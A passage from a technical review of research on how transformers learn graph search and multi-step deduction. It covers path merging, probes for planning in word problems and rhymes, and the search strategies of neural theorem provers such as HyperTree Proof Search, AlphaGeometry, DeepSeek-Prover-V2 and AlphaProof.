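Path merging starts from every node, including nodes unrelated to the facts or the goal. The same merging procedure would work if each node's set instead contained the nodes that lead *to* it.

In logical terms, each edge is a rule with one premise, and merging two sets combines rules, as in the step from "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals" to "cats are mammals". The model can do this before using the start node (the given fact) or the goal node (the statement to prove). It needs them only at the end, to find a child of the start node whose set contains the goal. The merging is therefore not necessarily goal-directed.

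This is wasteful for a solver that takes one step at a time. A graph of 41 nodes has 1,640 ordered pairs that might be connected, whereas a search from a single start node visits at most 40 others. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers and processes all positions in parallel, so it can use fewer layers by doing more work in each one. The model that Brinkmann and colleagues studied does something similar with its extra climbs, and they suggest that transformers may generally tend to learn parallel algorithms.

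Path merging also depends on rules having only one premise. If "quiet" requires both "big" and "young", it isn't enough to know that "quiet" can be reached from "young".

Saparov and colleagues found path merging in models without a causal mask, so every position could receive information from the whole graph, unlike in an ordinary language model. They also trained masked models, but only measured how well these learned the task and did not try to recover their algorithm. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) reports a partly similar process in masked models, which combined tokens layer by layer into larger pieces of the graph but also memorised structures.

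### Training data, model size and intermediate steps

Whether the models learned to search depended heavily on their training data. Saparov and colleagues compared three kinds of graphs, training each model on 883 million examples. In simple random graphs, the goal was usually close enough that the lookahead was only one or two steps. A model trained on these graphs did poorly on problems with a larger lookahead, such as five steps. A model trained on star graphs did reasonably well on some other graphs but less well on the random ones.

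Training on the third kind of graph gave nearly perfect results on all the tests. In these graphs, every lookahead up to 20 was equally common, and added nodes and edges made shortcuts useless. For instance, the model could no longer identify the start as the only node with no incoming edges. A model trained only on lookaheads up to 12 still handled 13 and 14, but nothing higher.

Even with balanced data, larger graphs were harder to learn. The researchers trained an eight-layer model 14 times for each graph size, with different random starting weights. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero. Larger models didn't solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, they reached an early plateau sooner, but the amount of training needed to learn the task had no clear relationship to model size. The models with a causal mask had the same difficulty, as did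 models given the edges as sentences like "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". All these models were tiny by current standards, and Saparov and colleagues don't rule out that much larger ones would learn to search.

Writing out intermediate steps made the task easier but didn't remove the difficulty. The researchers tried two methods:

- In *depth-first search*, the model received the nodes visited so far and had to predict the next one, which could mean returning from a dead end. Three layers were enough for all the graph sizes they tested.
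- In *selection-inference*, named after Creswell and colleagues' program, the model first picked a visited node with an unvisited child, then named the child. These models had four layers.

With both methods, models still struggled as graphs grew, and increasing model size didn't make learning easier overall. In the depth-first task, larger models needed fewer examples, but the extra computation per example cancelled out that advantage.

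The difficulty seems to lie in training rather than in what a transformer can represent. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that two layers are enough for a complete depth-first search if the model writes down each step. The first layer gathers the edges and the moves made so far. In the second layer, one attention head gives high scores to unvisited children, and another gives a lower score to the node the search came from, so the model goes back only when it has no unvisited child to try.

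They also proved that training can find this solution under favourable conditions. They fixed the first layer in advance and trained the second on a single carefully chosen graph whose nodes they kept relabelling. The resulting model can search other graphs with the same number of nodes. Saparov and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models entirely from scratch.

### How far can six layers reach?

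If the first layer of a six-layer model gathers the edges and each later layer climbs one edge, the model reaches five edges. With path merging, each later layer could double the distance instead, covering up to 32 edges. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a transformer can do much better on a related task.

Their model receives an undirected graph, whose edges can be followed both ways, and decides for every pair of nodes whether a path connects them. A graph's *diameter* is the greatest distance between any two connected nodes, measured along the shortest path. Ye and colleagues proved that L layers can solve the task for every graph with a diameter of up to 3^L, which is 729 for six layers.

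The proof represents the graph as a table A, with a 1 where two nodes are neighbours or the row and column stand for the same node, and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the table by itself gives longer connections, so the entry for two nodes in A^*k* is positive exactly when they are at most *k* steps apart. One layer can compute

A^*k* × A^*k* × A^*k* = A^(3*k*)

Suppose each node's position stores all nodes within *k* steps. Two nodes whose sets overlap are at most 2*k* steps apart, and attention can identify such pairs. Copying one node's set to the other's position then adds nodes up to 3*k* steps away. In a directed graph, an overlap isn't enough, because two nodes can both lead to a third without leading to each other. So if a model stores only which nodes each node can reach, it has to merge sets in a way that doubles the distance instead of tripling it.

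Ma and Sojoudi give a third figure for directed graphs, from a model they constructed. The model runs a depth-first search and checks before each move whether any unvisited child is close enough to the goal. With *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, it can look 1 + 2^(*k* − 3) steps ahead, or nine steps with six layers. Three of the layers are used for other steps, such as gathering edges and choosing the move, which shortens the reach.

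| Method | Reach with six layers | Graphs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing (Brinkmann and colleagues) | 5 edges | Trees | Next node |
| Depth-first search with lookahead (Ma and Sojoudi) | 9 edges | Directed | Next node |
| Connectivity (Ye and colleagues) | Diameter of 729 | Undirected | Connected or not, for every pair |

The figure of 729 doesn't mean that a six-layer model could find a path of that length. In a connected undirected graph, all the start node's neighbours are connected to the goal, so knowing that they are connected doesn't help the model choose between them. The proof also uses a simplified network, the *Disentangled Transformer*, in which each layer appends its results to the activations instead of mixing them with earlier ones, so the activations double in length with each layer. This network has no causal mask, and neither do Ma and Sojoudi's lookahead model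 or the models in which Saparov and colleagues found path merging.

The limit is exact if the network's weights aren't negative. For any such weights, there is a graph with a diameter of 3^L + 1 on which the network makes a mistake. The researchers' experiments fit this result, even though the networks they trained could have negative weights. Two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate only for nodes up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer networks only for nodes up to 27 steps apart. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9.

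### Problems beyond the model's reach teach a shortcut

A model that can represent the right algorithm may still not learn it. Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on random graphs with 20 nodes. It was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but nearly always failed on graphs made of two separate chains of 10 nodes each. The ends of each chain are nine steps apart, so a two-layer model can represent a solution.

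The model had learned the shortcut of treating two nodes as connected if both had many neighbours. This often works in random graphs, but it fails when a graph consists of two separate, densely connected groups.

Ye and colleagues trace the shortcut to training graphs with a diameter above 3^L. In such a graph, the correct algorithm misses connections between the most distant nodes. The model can get some of these pairs right by counting neighbours, so training reinforces the shortcut. Graphs with separate parts have the opposite effect, because the shortcut predicts connections that don't exist.

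The researchers proved that, in the simplified network, training eliminates the shortcut if this penalty outweighs the reward. The theorem assumes that the weights are not negative and treat all node labels alike. Training favours the algorithm when most training graphs are within the network's reach, and the shortcut when many connected graphs are beyond it.

This suggests that leaving out graphs beyond the model's reach could fix the problem. When the researchers limited the training graphs to a diameter of 9, the standard two-layer transformer learned to handle the separate chains. Including a few graphs beyond the limit did no harm, but removing too many difficult graphs did. A one-layer network with a reach of three steps didn't learn to handle distances of three when its training graphs had a diameter of at most two. Adding layers without adjusting the training data may therefore not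 help.

### Which graphs are learnable from examples?

The structure of the graph matters too. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained four-layer transformers on examples from one fixed graph. Each example named two nodes and indicated whether a path led from the first to the second. The prompt never contained the graph, so the models had to store what they learned about it in their weights.

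The researchers compared grids with sets of separate chains. In a two-dimensional grid, every node has two coordinates, and each edge increases one of them. A path leads from one node to another exactly when neither coordinate decreases. For example, there is a path from (1, 2) to (3, 2), but not from (1, 2) to (3, 1). A model that learned these coordinates could answer by comparing them, without following any edges. Separate chains have no such simple coordinates, because a node further along one chain can't be reached from any node on another.

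On a two-dimensional grid of 100 nodes, the models were almost perfect on pairs they hadn't seen, and larger models did better. With the same number of nodes arranged in 10 chains, accuracy stayed at about 80% even for larger models. Grids with more dimensions and graphs with more chains were also harder.

Adding nodes helped more than enlarging the model. With 200 or more nodes in the 10 chains, accuracy came close to 100%. A larger graph provides more pairs to train on, and longer chains give the model more examples of connected nodes. However, larger graphs made learning harder in Saparov and colleagues' experiments, where each prompt contained a new graph.

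Roy and Saparov measured only the models' performance, so they didn't establish whether the models had learned coordinates. If the models did learn them, coordinates would be another way to determine whether one node leads to another without searching in either direction.

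## Signs of goal-directed planning behind forward text

Brinkmann and colleagues examined the internals of a transformer and found that it worked backward from the goal before writing a path forward, but its task involved only a tree of labeled nodes. It is harder to tell whether models that write solutions in sentences do something similar, because the order of the written steps doesn't show whether the model worked backward first.

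### Word problems with a known dependency graph

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that generates school-style word problems and trained a small transformer only on these. (They are a different team from the Ye and colleagues who studied graph connectivity.) They trained their own model because nobody knows which maths problems were in an existing model's training data. It used the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and about 100 million parameters.

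One of their problems asks how many backpacks Central High has. Its statements, which appear in random order, amount to the following:

- Each dance studio has 17 school daypacks.
- Each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks.
- Central High has as many film studios as those two numbers added together.
- To get the school daypacks in each film studio, add 12 to the sum of its messenger backpacks and Central High's film studios.
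- Two more statements give the numbers of film studios and dance studios at another school, Riverview High.

Numbers wrap around at 23 to keep the arithmetic easy, so Central High has 17 + 13 = 7 film studios. Each studio has 12 + 13 + 7 = 9 school daypacks and therefore 9 + 13 = 22 backpacks. The answer is 7 × 22 = 16.

In a problem's *dependency graph*, an arrow runs to each quantity from every quantity needed to compute it. A solver that works backward from the question never has to choose between rules, because each quantity can be computed in only one way, but a forward solver has to choose which quantity to compute next. For example, once it knows that each film studio has 22 backpacks, it can compute either the answer or the number of film studios at Riverview High, which isn't needed for the answer.

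The solutions in the training data worked forward and contained only the quantities needed for the answer. To imitate them, the model had to leave out Riverview High without training on any explanation of why it is irrelevant.

### Short solutions to longer problems

Ye and colleagues trained a language model on problems that take up to 21 arithmetic operations. It solved 99.5% of new problems with exactly 21 operations, 96.0% of those with 28, and 84.3% of those with 32, although the last two groups were longer than any problem in its training. No test problem shared its solution pattern with a training problem.

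The model's correct solutions contained an average of 0.00 unneeded quantities, to two decimal places, even on the longer problems. The researchers then made the test harder by generating a problem for one question and asking a different one. This changed which quantities were needed and produced problems unlike those in training. The average rose to 0.44 on the largest problems, so the model's selection of quantities depended partly on the kind of problem it had trained on.

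These solutions are written forward, but the goal determines which steps they include. Magic sets work similarly, marking what is relevant before deriving it. The solutions alone don't show when the model works out what is relevant. It could identify all the needed quantities before it starts writing, or check at each sentence which of the available quantities the question depends on.

### What the probes found

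Ye and colleagues cut the text off at a certain point, added the name of a quantity, and trained linear probes to answer yes-or-no questions about that quantity from the last layer's activations. They froze the model except for a small adjustment to its input layer. The table shows results for problems that were longer than any in training and ended with the question.

| Operations | Correct solutions | Probe: is it needed? | Probe: can it be computed next? | Probe: both, when the answer is yes |
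|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 96.0% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 95.0% |
| 30 | 91.0% | 97.9% | 99.0% | 92.9% |
| 32 | 84.3% | 95.5% | 98.9% | 90.4% |

The first probe read the activations before the model began writing its solution, and the other two read them between sentences. The last column covers only quantities that are both needed and ready, because a probe that always predicted "no" would be right 92% of the time overall.

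Another probe tested whether one quantity depends on another, directly or through others. It was about 99% accurate before the model had received the question, including for quantities that turned out to be irrelevant, which a backward solver would never examine. The result is closer to path merging, in which a transformer works out what leads to what before it uses the goal.

The results from the probe for needed quantities looked more like backward reasoning. The probe could identify needed quantities close to the question in the graph from early layers, but more distant ones only from later layers, as if the model traced the dependencies back a little further in each layer. Depth also mattered for accuracy. A 20-layer model solved 87.4% of the problems with 32 operations, while a 4-layer model about twice as large solved 27.3%.

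It is unclear how these two findings fit together, because a model that had already worked out all the dependencies could look up whether the answer depends on a quantity without tracing anything. The method may explain this. Adding a quantity's name gives the model more text to process with the whole problem in view, so it may only then work out whether the answer depends on that quantity. The probes therefore show that the model can identify which quantities are needed without writing any steps, but not that it has a complete list ready when it starts to write.

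The model's mistakes are further evidence. On the largest problems with a replaced question, it wrote 1,566 unneeded quantities in otherwise correct solutions. The probe had classified 76% of them as needed before the model started writing, although it classified 92% of all quantities correctly. This links the probe's classifications to the model's choices. But the model could also make the same mistake twice, once when the researchers add the name and again when it chooses its next step.

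Ye and colleagues conclude that a model trained on enough forward solutions can learn to think backward, at least for problems like these. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed to learn this from star graphs of a single size, but the word problems include many short ones, and similar variety helped in Frydenlund's experiments.

Reasoning that a model doesn't write out may also run forward. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained eight-layer models to judge immediately whether a statement follows from a theory. Some models also learned to write out forward-chaining proofs of the same problems, which raised the accuracy of their immediate answers by an average of 18.9 percentage points on problems from a different generator. They suggest that this training brings the immediate answers closer to forward chaining, though an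 increase in accuracy can't show which way the hidden computation runs.

### Selecting statements before combining them

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, looked for the proof in a model's attention weights. They measured how strongly the model attended to each statement in each layer and used a simple classifier to answer two questions: whether the statement belongs to the proof, and where in the proof it belongs. They compared the classifier's F1 score with its score on a network with random weights:

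score = (F1 − F1 of the random network) / (1 − F1 of the random network)

A score of 0 means the trained model's attention is no more informative than the random network's, and a score of 1 means the classifier makes no mistakes.

In one study, researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2 to find, for example, the third-smallest of 16 numbers. Its lower layers attended to the three smallest numbers, and its upper layers picked the right one. The researchers then gave Meta's LLaMA 7B ProofWriter problems that need at most one inference. The score for selecting statements levelled off by the second layer, while the score for arranging them rose until the middle layers. LLaMA seems to find relevant statements first and then combine them.

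This order suggests that the question guides the selection, but a proof with a single inference has no intermediate conclusions, so it can't distinguish forward from backward chaining. Its statements may also be easy to find because they share words with the question.

The selection score also poorly predicts whether the model answers correctly. On problems with 24 statements, the score was 9%, but LLaMA answered 86% correctly. On school science questions with one inference, the score was 97%, but LLaMA answered 56% correctly. The model may select statements in ways that average attention doesn't reveal, and it may attend to the right statements without using them properly.

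### Information a model has but may not use

A probe can predict a model's future tokens even when the model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no plan. They criticise studies that treat successful prediction as planning. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), for instance, probes predict properties of a response, such as its length, from the model's activations before the model writes the first token.

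A model can hold information about a route it doesn't take. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes path-finding problems with more than one correct branch. Before the model wrote its path, its activations contained 7.6 times as much information about the correct branch it would not take as about an unrelated decoy. For longer paths, the ratio was 1.45. A researcher using a probe might therefore find the unused branch and mistake it for the model's plan.

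The objection is less damaging to Ye and colleagues' main result, because their model's solutions leave out irrelevant quantities, so something in the model must distinguish these from the needed ones. It is still uncertain whether the model uses the information that the probe reads to make this distinction. Testing this requires intervening on the network.

Hou and colleagues ran a test of this kind on GPT-2. When they removed attention heads that focused on numbers of a particular size, accuracy fell sharply once they had removed 10% of the heads. Removing 40% of the heads, starting with those that focused on particular positions in the list, made little difference. GPT-2 therefore relied on the size-focused heads. They did not repeat the test on LLaMA's proofs.

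### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known intervention of this kind comes from a study of poetry in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model, using units called *features* that often stand for a recognisable concept. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

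The researchers then suppressed these features and activated one for "green" instead. This changed the last word of the line, but only when they intervened at the line break. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. It often changed the rest of the line to fit. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote, "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

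The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" earlier in the line, which sets up the comparison. Here an internal goal clearly influences the words that lead up to it, even though the model writes from left to right. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some. They describe their cases as existence proofs, not as estimates of how often models plan.

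The result has limited relevance to deduction. A model writing a poem can choose any suitable rhyme, and it needs only a plausible phrase to reach a word like "rabbit". In a proof, the goal is fixed, each step has to follow from earlier ones, and a subgoal may create further subgoals.

Another example from the same study is closer to deduction, and its hidden steps run forward. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

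Later studies of rhyme disagree about how common such planning is. Hanna and Ameisen define forward planning as an internal representation causing a later word, and backward planning as that representation also shaping the words before it. (Neither term refers to the direction of chaining.) They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the rhyme in the new line made it no more likely than those in the original line did, so they found little sign of backward planning.

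In contrast, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report planning in all 23 models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. The model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than expected by chance. This test is easier to pass because even a slight influence of the rhyme on the line is enough.

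Steering at the end of the first line can also change the rhyme without changing a plan. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 retrieves the rhyming sound from the first line as it nears the end of the second, so if researchers have altered the sound there, the model will use the altered version. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested three model families and could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all of them. When they replaced activations, however, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information.

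### Probing larger reasoning models

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed models that reason at length before they answer. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the same 12 tasks. At each point in the reasoning, they tested whether probes could predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the total length of the reasoning.

One task was to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. With Qwen3-32B, the probe assigned the right answer a probability of only 0.51 just before the model counted the last digit, and 0.94 just after. In another task, the model had to decide whether two nodes lie on the same cycle of a graph. The probe could read the answer only once the model had written out a complete path or cycle. Xu and colleagues conclude that models look only a short way ahead.

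These results don't contradict Ye and colleagues, whose model could identify the quantities it needed before it had computed them, because a model can know which steps lead to an answer without knowing the answer. Counting digits and following a cycle also leave little to plan, since the next step is always obvious. The results show that these models don't finish the computation internally before writing it out, but they don't show whether the goal guides the choice of steps when several are possible.

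On general knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. But these predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it skipped the reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore interpret the predictions as reflecting a rough first impression rather than a plan.

Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs* (directed graphs without cycles), come closest to probing for the proof itself. They gave Qwen3 models a ProofWriter theory followed by one statement from the proof. Linear probes predicted how deep in the proof the statement was, how far it was from other statements, and which of them it was directly connected to. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the probes worked best around layer 25, and they did far better than probes given only the statement or its words.

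These probes test whether a model represents how the statements of a proof fit together. They don't test whether it can distinguish needed statements from unneeded ones, because all the statements come from the correct proof. A model could also work out a statement's depth by chaining forward from the facts, without using the goal.

Zhong and colleagues also tracked activations while the models wrote. The proof became steadily easier to reconstruct from these activations in runs that ended with the right answer, but it hardly did in failed runs. This suggests that much of the structure develops during the writing.

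Finally, the researchers intervened in Qwen3-4B. After the first 384 tokens of a solution, they adjusted the model's activations so that the probes' readings moved closer to the correct proof. They tested this on 121 problems that the model had originally got wrong, with three continuations per problem. Of the 363 continuations, 47 were correct without an adjustment, 63 with one adjustment and 73 with three. Accuracy hardly changed on problems the model had originally solved.

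The probed activations therefore affect the model's reasoning. But the researchers needed the correct proof to calculate each nudge, so they may have supplied information that the model had not found. The experiment shows that a better internal representation of the proof can help a model reach the answer, but it doesn't show that the model normally builds one by working back from the goal.

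## Forward and backward steps in formal theorem provers

When a language model reasons in prose, researchers have to infer from its text or activations how it chose each step. A *proof assistant*, a program in which people write mathematical proofs as code, leaves a clearer record because it checks every step and displays what still needs a proof. When a model works with one, researchers can see which statements the search visited, but not why the model suggested them.

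### Goals, tactics and "have"

In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the *goal state* lists the available hypotheses and the statement still to be proved. The user changes this state with commands called *tactics*. According to the Lean manual, the tactic `apply` matches a rule's conclusion with the goal and creates new goals for the rule's premises, which is a step of backward chaining. `exact` finishes a goal by supplying a direct proof of it.

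*LoVe Demo 3*, a set of course notes by Baanen, Bentkamp and colleagues, describes tactics as "a backward proof mechanism". Tactics in the Rocq proof assistant also work mainly backward, although its manual says that forward reasoning is probably more common in human proofs.

Lean users can reason forward with `have`, which states an intermediate claim. The claim becomes a subgoal, and once the user proves it, it becomes a hypothesis. The table shows two Lean proofs that Charlie is quiet. The facts are the hypotheses `big` and `blue`, and the rules are `r1` (blue people are kind), `r2` (kind people are young) and `r3` (anyone big and young is quiet).

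| Step | Backward proof | Goals left | Forward proof | Fact added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `apply r3` | Big, Young | `have kind : Kind := r1 blue` | Kind |
| 2 | `exact big` | Young | `have young : Young := r2 kind` | Young |
| 3 | `apply r2` | Kind | `exact r3 big young` | Quiet (the goal) |
| 4 | `apply r1` | Blue | | |
| 5 | `exact blue` | None | | |

Lean converts the tactics into a *proof term*, a single expression that it can check. For the backward proof, the term is `r3 big (r2 (r1 blue))`. The forward proof's term also names the two intermediate results, but it applies the same rules to the same facts.

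A `have` step can come from backward search. A user might notice that `r3` requires Charlie to be young, write `have young : Young`, and only then look for a proof. The user would have found this claim by working back from the goal, even though the finished proof reads forward. Some tactics also run their own search, so a single line can stand for many hidden steps. For example, `linarith` searches for a contradiction in a set of inequalities.

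### Backward search with HyperTree Proof Search

Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, built a prover that starts from the theorem and works backward. One part of its language model, the *policy*, reads a goal and suggests tactics. Another part, the *critic*, estimates the probability that the prover can prove a goal. The program stores the results in an AND-OR structure, with goals as OR nodes and tactics as AND nodes. It repeats three steps:

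1. *Selection.* Starting from the theorem, the program picks a tactic for each goal until it reaches goals it hasn't tried yet. It follows all the subgoals of a chosen tactic, so it selects a whole partial proof instead of a single path.
2. *Expansion.* The policy suggests tactics for the untried goals. The proof assistant runs them, rejects invalid ones and returns the new subgoals.
3. *Back-propagation.* The program passes values from the selected subgoals up to the theorem.

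A solved goal has a value of 1, and a goal for which every tactic has failed has a value of 0. The critic supplies the values of the others. The value of a parent goal is the product of its subgoals' values:

v(goal) = v(subgoal 1) × v(subgoal 2) × …

If a tactic leaves two subgoals with values of 0.9 and 0.5, the parent gets 0.45. This treats the subgoals as independent, which Lample and colleagues assume for simplicity. The program then averages the values a tactic has received over all its visits. In the next selection step, for Lean, it picks the tactic with the highest score:

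score = Q + *c* × P × √N / (1 + *n*)

Q is the tactic's average value, P is the probability the policy gives it, N is the number of visits to the goal, *n* is the number of times the program has tried the tactic, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and the program has visited a goal nine times. A tactic tried eight times, with Q = 0.3 and P = 0.6, scores 0.3 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.5. A tactic tried once, with Q = 0.2 and P = 0.4, scores 0.2 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 0.8, so the program explores the second tactic despite its lower average.

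The critic helps the program avoid unprovable subgoals, much like the estimate in AO*. But backward search in mathematics has a difficulty that the Max problem lacks. Lample and colleagues give the example of proving 2 + 2 = 4 in Metamath, a simpler proof system. The first step uses the rule that if A = B and C = B, then A = C. The goal determines A and C, but the prover has to come up with B, which in this proof is 2 + (1 + 1). It could choose infinitely many other expressions, so it can't list all the possible steps.

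miniF2F is a collection of 488 formalised problems, many from school competitions, and half of them form the test set. In May 2022, the prover solved 41.0% of the test problems with 64 attempts per problem, compared with 36.6% for GPT-f, the previous best system.

Ablations of the prover, which remove or change one part at a time, show that guidance and training data matter. Without the critic, the success rate fell from 57.4% to 52.2% on Metamath test theorems and from 78.1% to 65.6% on a set of mathematical identities. Training the policy only on the shortest proofs of solved goals, instead of on all the proofs it had found, raised the success rate on the identities from 40.6% to 78.1%. None of the ablations compares backward search with forward search, so the results don't show that the prover succeeded because it worked backward.

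### Forward deduction in AlphaGeometry

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that takes nearly the opposite approach. A symbolic engine applies geometric rules to the premises of a problem until it proves the theorem or nothing new follows. The rules are Horn clauses, so this is forward chaining to a fixed point. The engine alternates between these rules and an algebraic method that derives equations about angles, ratios and distances.

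If the engine hasn't derived the theorem, a language model suggests an additional point, and the engine starts again with that point included. Suppose the goal is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The model can add D, the midpoint of BC. The corresponding sides of triangles ABD and ACD are then equal, so the angles at B and C are equal too.

Forward chaining may never finish when its rules can create new objects. This division of labour avoids that classical problem because only the language model can add points. The engine works through the consequences of each addition before the next one, and with the set of points fixed, it usually finishes within seconds or at most a few minutes.

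AlphaGeometry's engine doesn't use the goal to decide what to derive, but its language model receives the theorem's conclusion along with the premises, so the goal can influence which points the model adds. Choosing D is similar to choosing B in the Metamath proof because in both cases the prover needs an object that the problem doesn't mention, whether it searches forward or backward.

### Training data from tracing back

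Few geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can check, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own:

1. They sampled nearly a billion random sets of premises, without choosing any theorem to prove.
2. The engine derived everything it could from each set and recorded which statements it had used for each conclusion.
3. For each conclusion, a *traceback* algorithm followed these records back to the premises that the conclusion depended on.
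4. The conclusion became a theorem, and the recorded steps became its proof.

Some proofs used points that weren't needed to state the theorem. In one example, the proof that HA is perpendicular to BC uses points D and E, although neither is needed to construct those lines. The researchers moved such points from the premises into the proof, so a model learning to write the proof had to learn to introduce them.

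The traceback runs from conclusion to premises, but it only removes what the proof doesn't need. It isn't a backward search, because the engine has already found and recorded the proof. The procedure produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which included additional points. Trinh and colleagues trained the model on all of them and then fine-tuned it on those 9 million.

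AlphaGeometry also prunes its solutions. After it finds a proof, it tries leaving out added points and reruns the engine to check whether the theorem still follows. The final proof doesn't show how many irrelevant statements the engine derived. In a problem from the 2004 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), tracing back revealed that the proof never used one of the premises, which gave a more general theorem.

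The test set contained 30 geometry problems from the IMO since 2000. The table gives the results as of January 2024.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules only | 7 |
| Geometric rules and algebra | 14 |
| The same engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| The same engine with constructions from human-designed rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The last four systems use the same forward engine, so differences in their results come from the added points. The engine solved only one more problem with GPT-4's suggestions than it did alone, but 11 more with those of the specially trained model. The main experiments don't include a backward engine with the same rules, or a language model that adds points without seeing the conclusion. They show that good constructions help, but not that forward deduction works better than backward search.

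### Sketches and subgoals in DeepSeek-Prover-V2

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, combined the two directions to produce training data for a Lean prover. A general-purpose language model, DeepSeek-V3, first planned a proof in ordinary language. It then translated the plan into a series of `have` claims, each followed by `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters tried to prove each claim and could use the earlier claims as premises. For example, if the claims were that Charlie is kind and then that he is young, the smaller model could assume that he is kind when it tried to prove that he is young.

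The sketch runs forward, since each claim can support the next. But DeepSeek-V3 already had the theorem when it wrote the sketch, and could have found the claims by working backward from it. The smaller model then treated each claim as a separate goal. This helps whether the claims were found by working forward or backward, because a failed attempt at one doesn't affect the proofs of the others.

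The researchers collected hundreds of problems that the smaller model couldn't solve in one attempt but for which it had proved every claim in the sketch. They joined the proofs of these claims, added DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, and used the results to start training the final prover. That prover writes a complete proof in one attempt, which Lean then checks. It doesn't search through tactics one at a time, so the order of its Lean code is again only the order in which it wrote the proof.

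During training, the prover's proofs often departed from the plan in its own chain of thought. Ren and colleagues therefore penalised proofs early in training for leaving out planned claims, and report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that required many steps. Training can thus bring a model's proofs closer to its written plans.

In April 2025, the largest version solved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems with 8,192 attempts per problem. It also solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam undergraduate competition. The closest thing to a test of planning compares writing a chain of thought before the Lean proof with writing the proof immediately.

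| Model size | Chain of thought | miniF2F, 8,192 attempts | PutnamBench, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | No | 75.0% | 23 |
| 7 billion | Yes | 82.0% | 11 |
| 671 billion | No | 78.3% | 16 |
| 671 billion | Yes | 88.9% | 49 |

The chain of thought helped in three of the four comparisons. On PutnamBench, the smaller model did better without it, partly because it had learned a technique for problems about the sizes of finite sets. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction, or even of planning, because the chain of thought also gives the model much more text to work in. On miniF2F, the larger model wrote about 6,750 tokens per answer with it and 760 without. The main experiments don't compare forward sketches with backward ones.

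### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, searches through Lean tactics one at a time. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the search. This search is similar to that of Lample and colleagues, with a model that suggests tactics and estimates how promising each state is, but the two systems pass values from subgoals to goals differently.

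AlphaProof's value for a goal is minus the estimated number of tactics still needed to prove it. When a tactic splits a goal into subgoals, the program passes up the lowest value, which belongs to the hardest subgoal. If two subgoals need 3 and 10 more tactics, it passes up −10. A third subgoal that needs 8 would change nothing, whereas in HyperTree Proof Search every additional uncertain subgoal lowers the product. Hubert and colleagues say their rule encourages the system to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. The search also prioritizes the subgoal that seems hardest, in line with artint.info's advice on ordering subgoals.

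AlphaProof starts its search from the theorem, but its tactics can work forward by adding to the hypotheses as well as backward by reducing the goal. It can use `have` to introduce claims and `let` to define new objects. In one example from the paper, a tactic defines *p* as the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1. This is a standard way to find a prime larger than *n*, because no number from 2 to *n* divides *n*! + 1. The main results don't include the number of forward steps or AlphaProof's performance without them.

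To disprove a statement, AlphaProof has to prove its negation in a separate search. This need for two searches is a disadvantage of backward reasoning, according to He and Roy. But proving negations was useful at the 2024 IMO, where several problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggested hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

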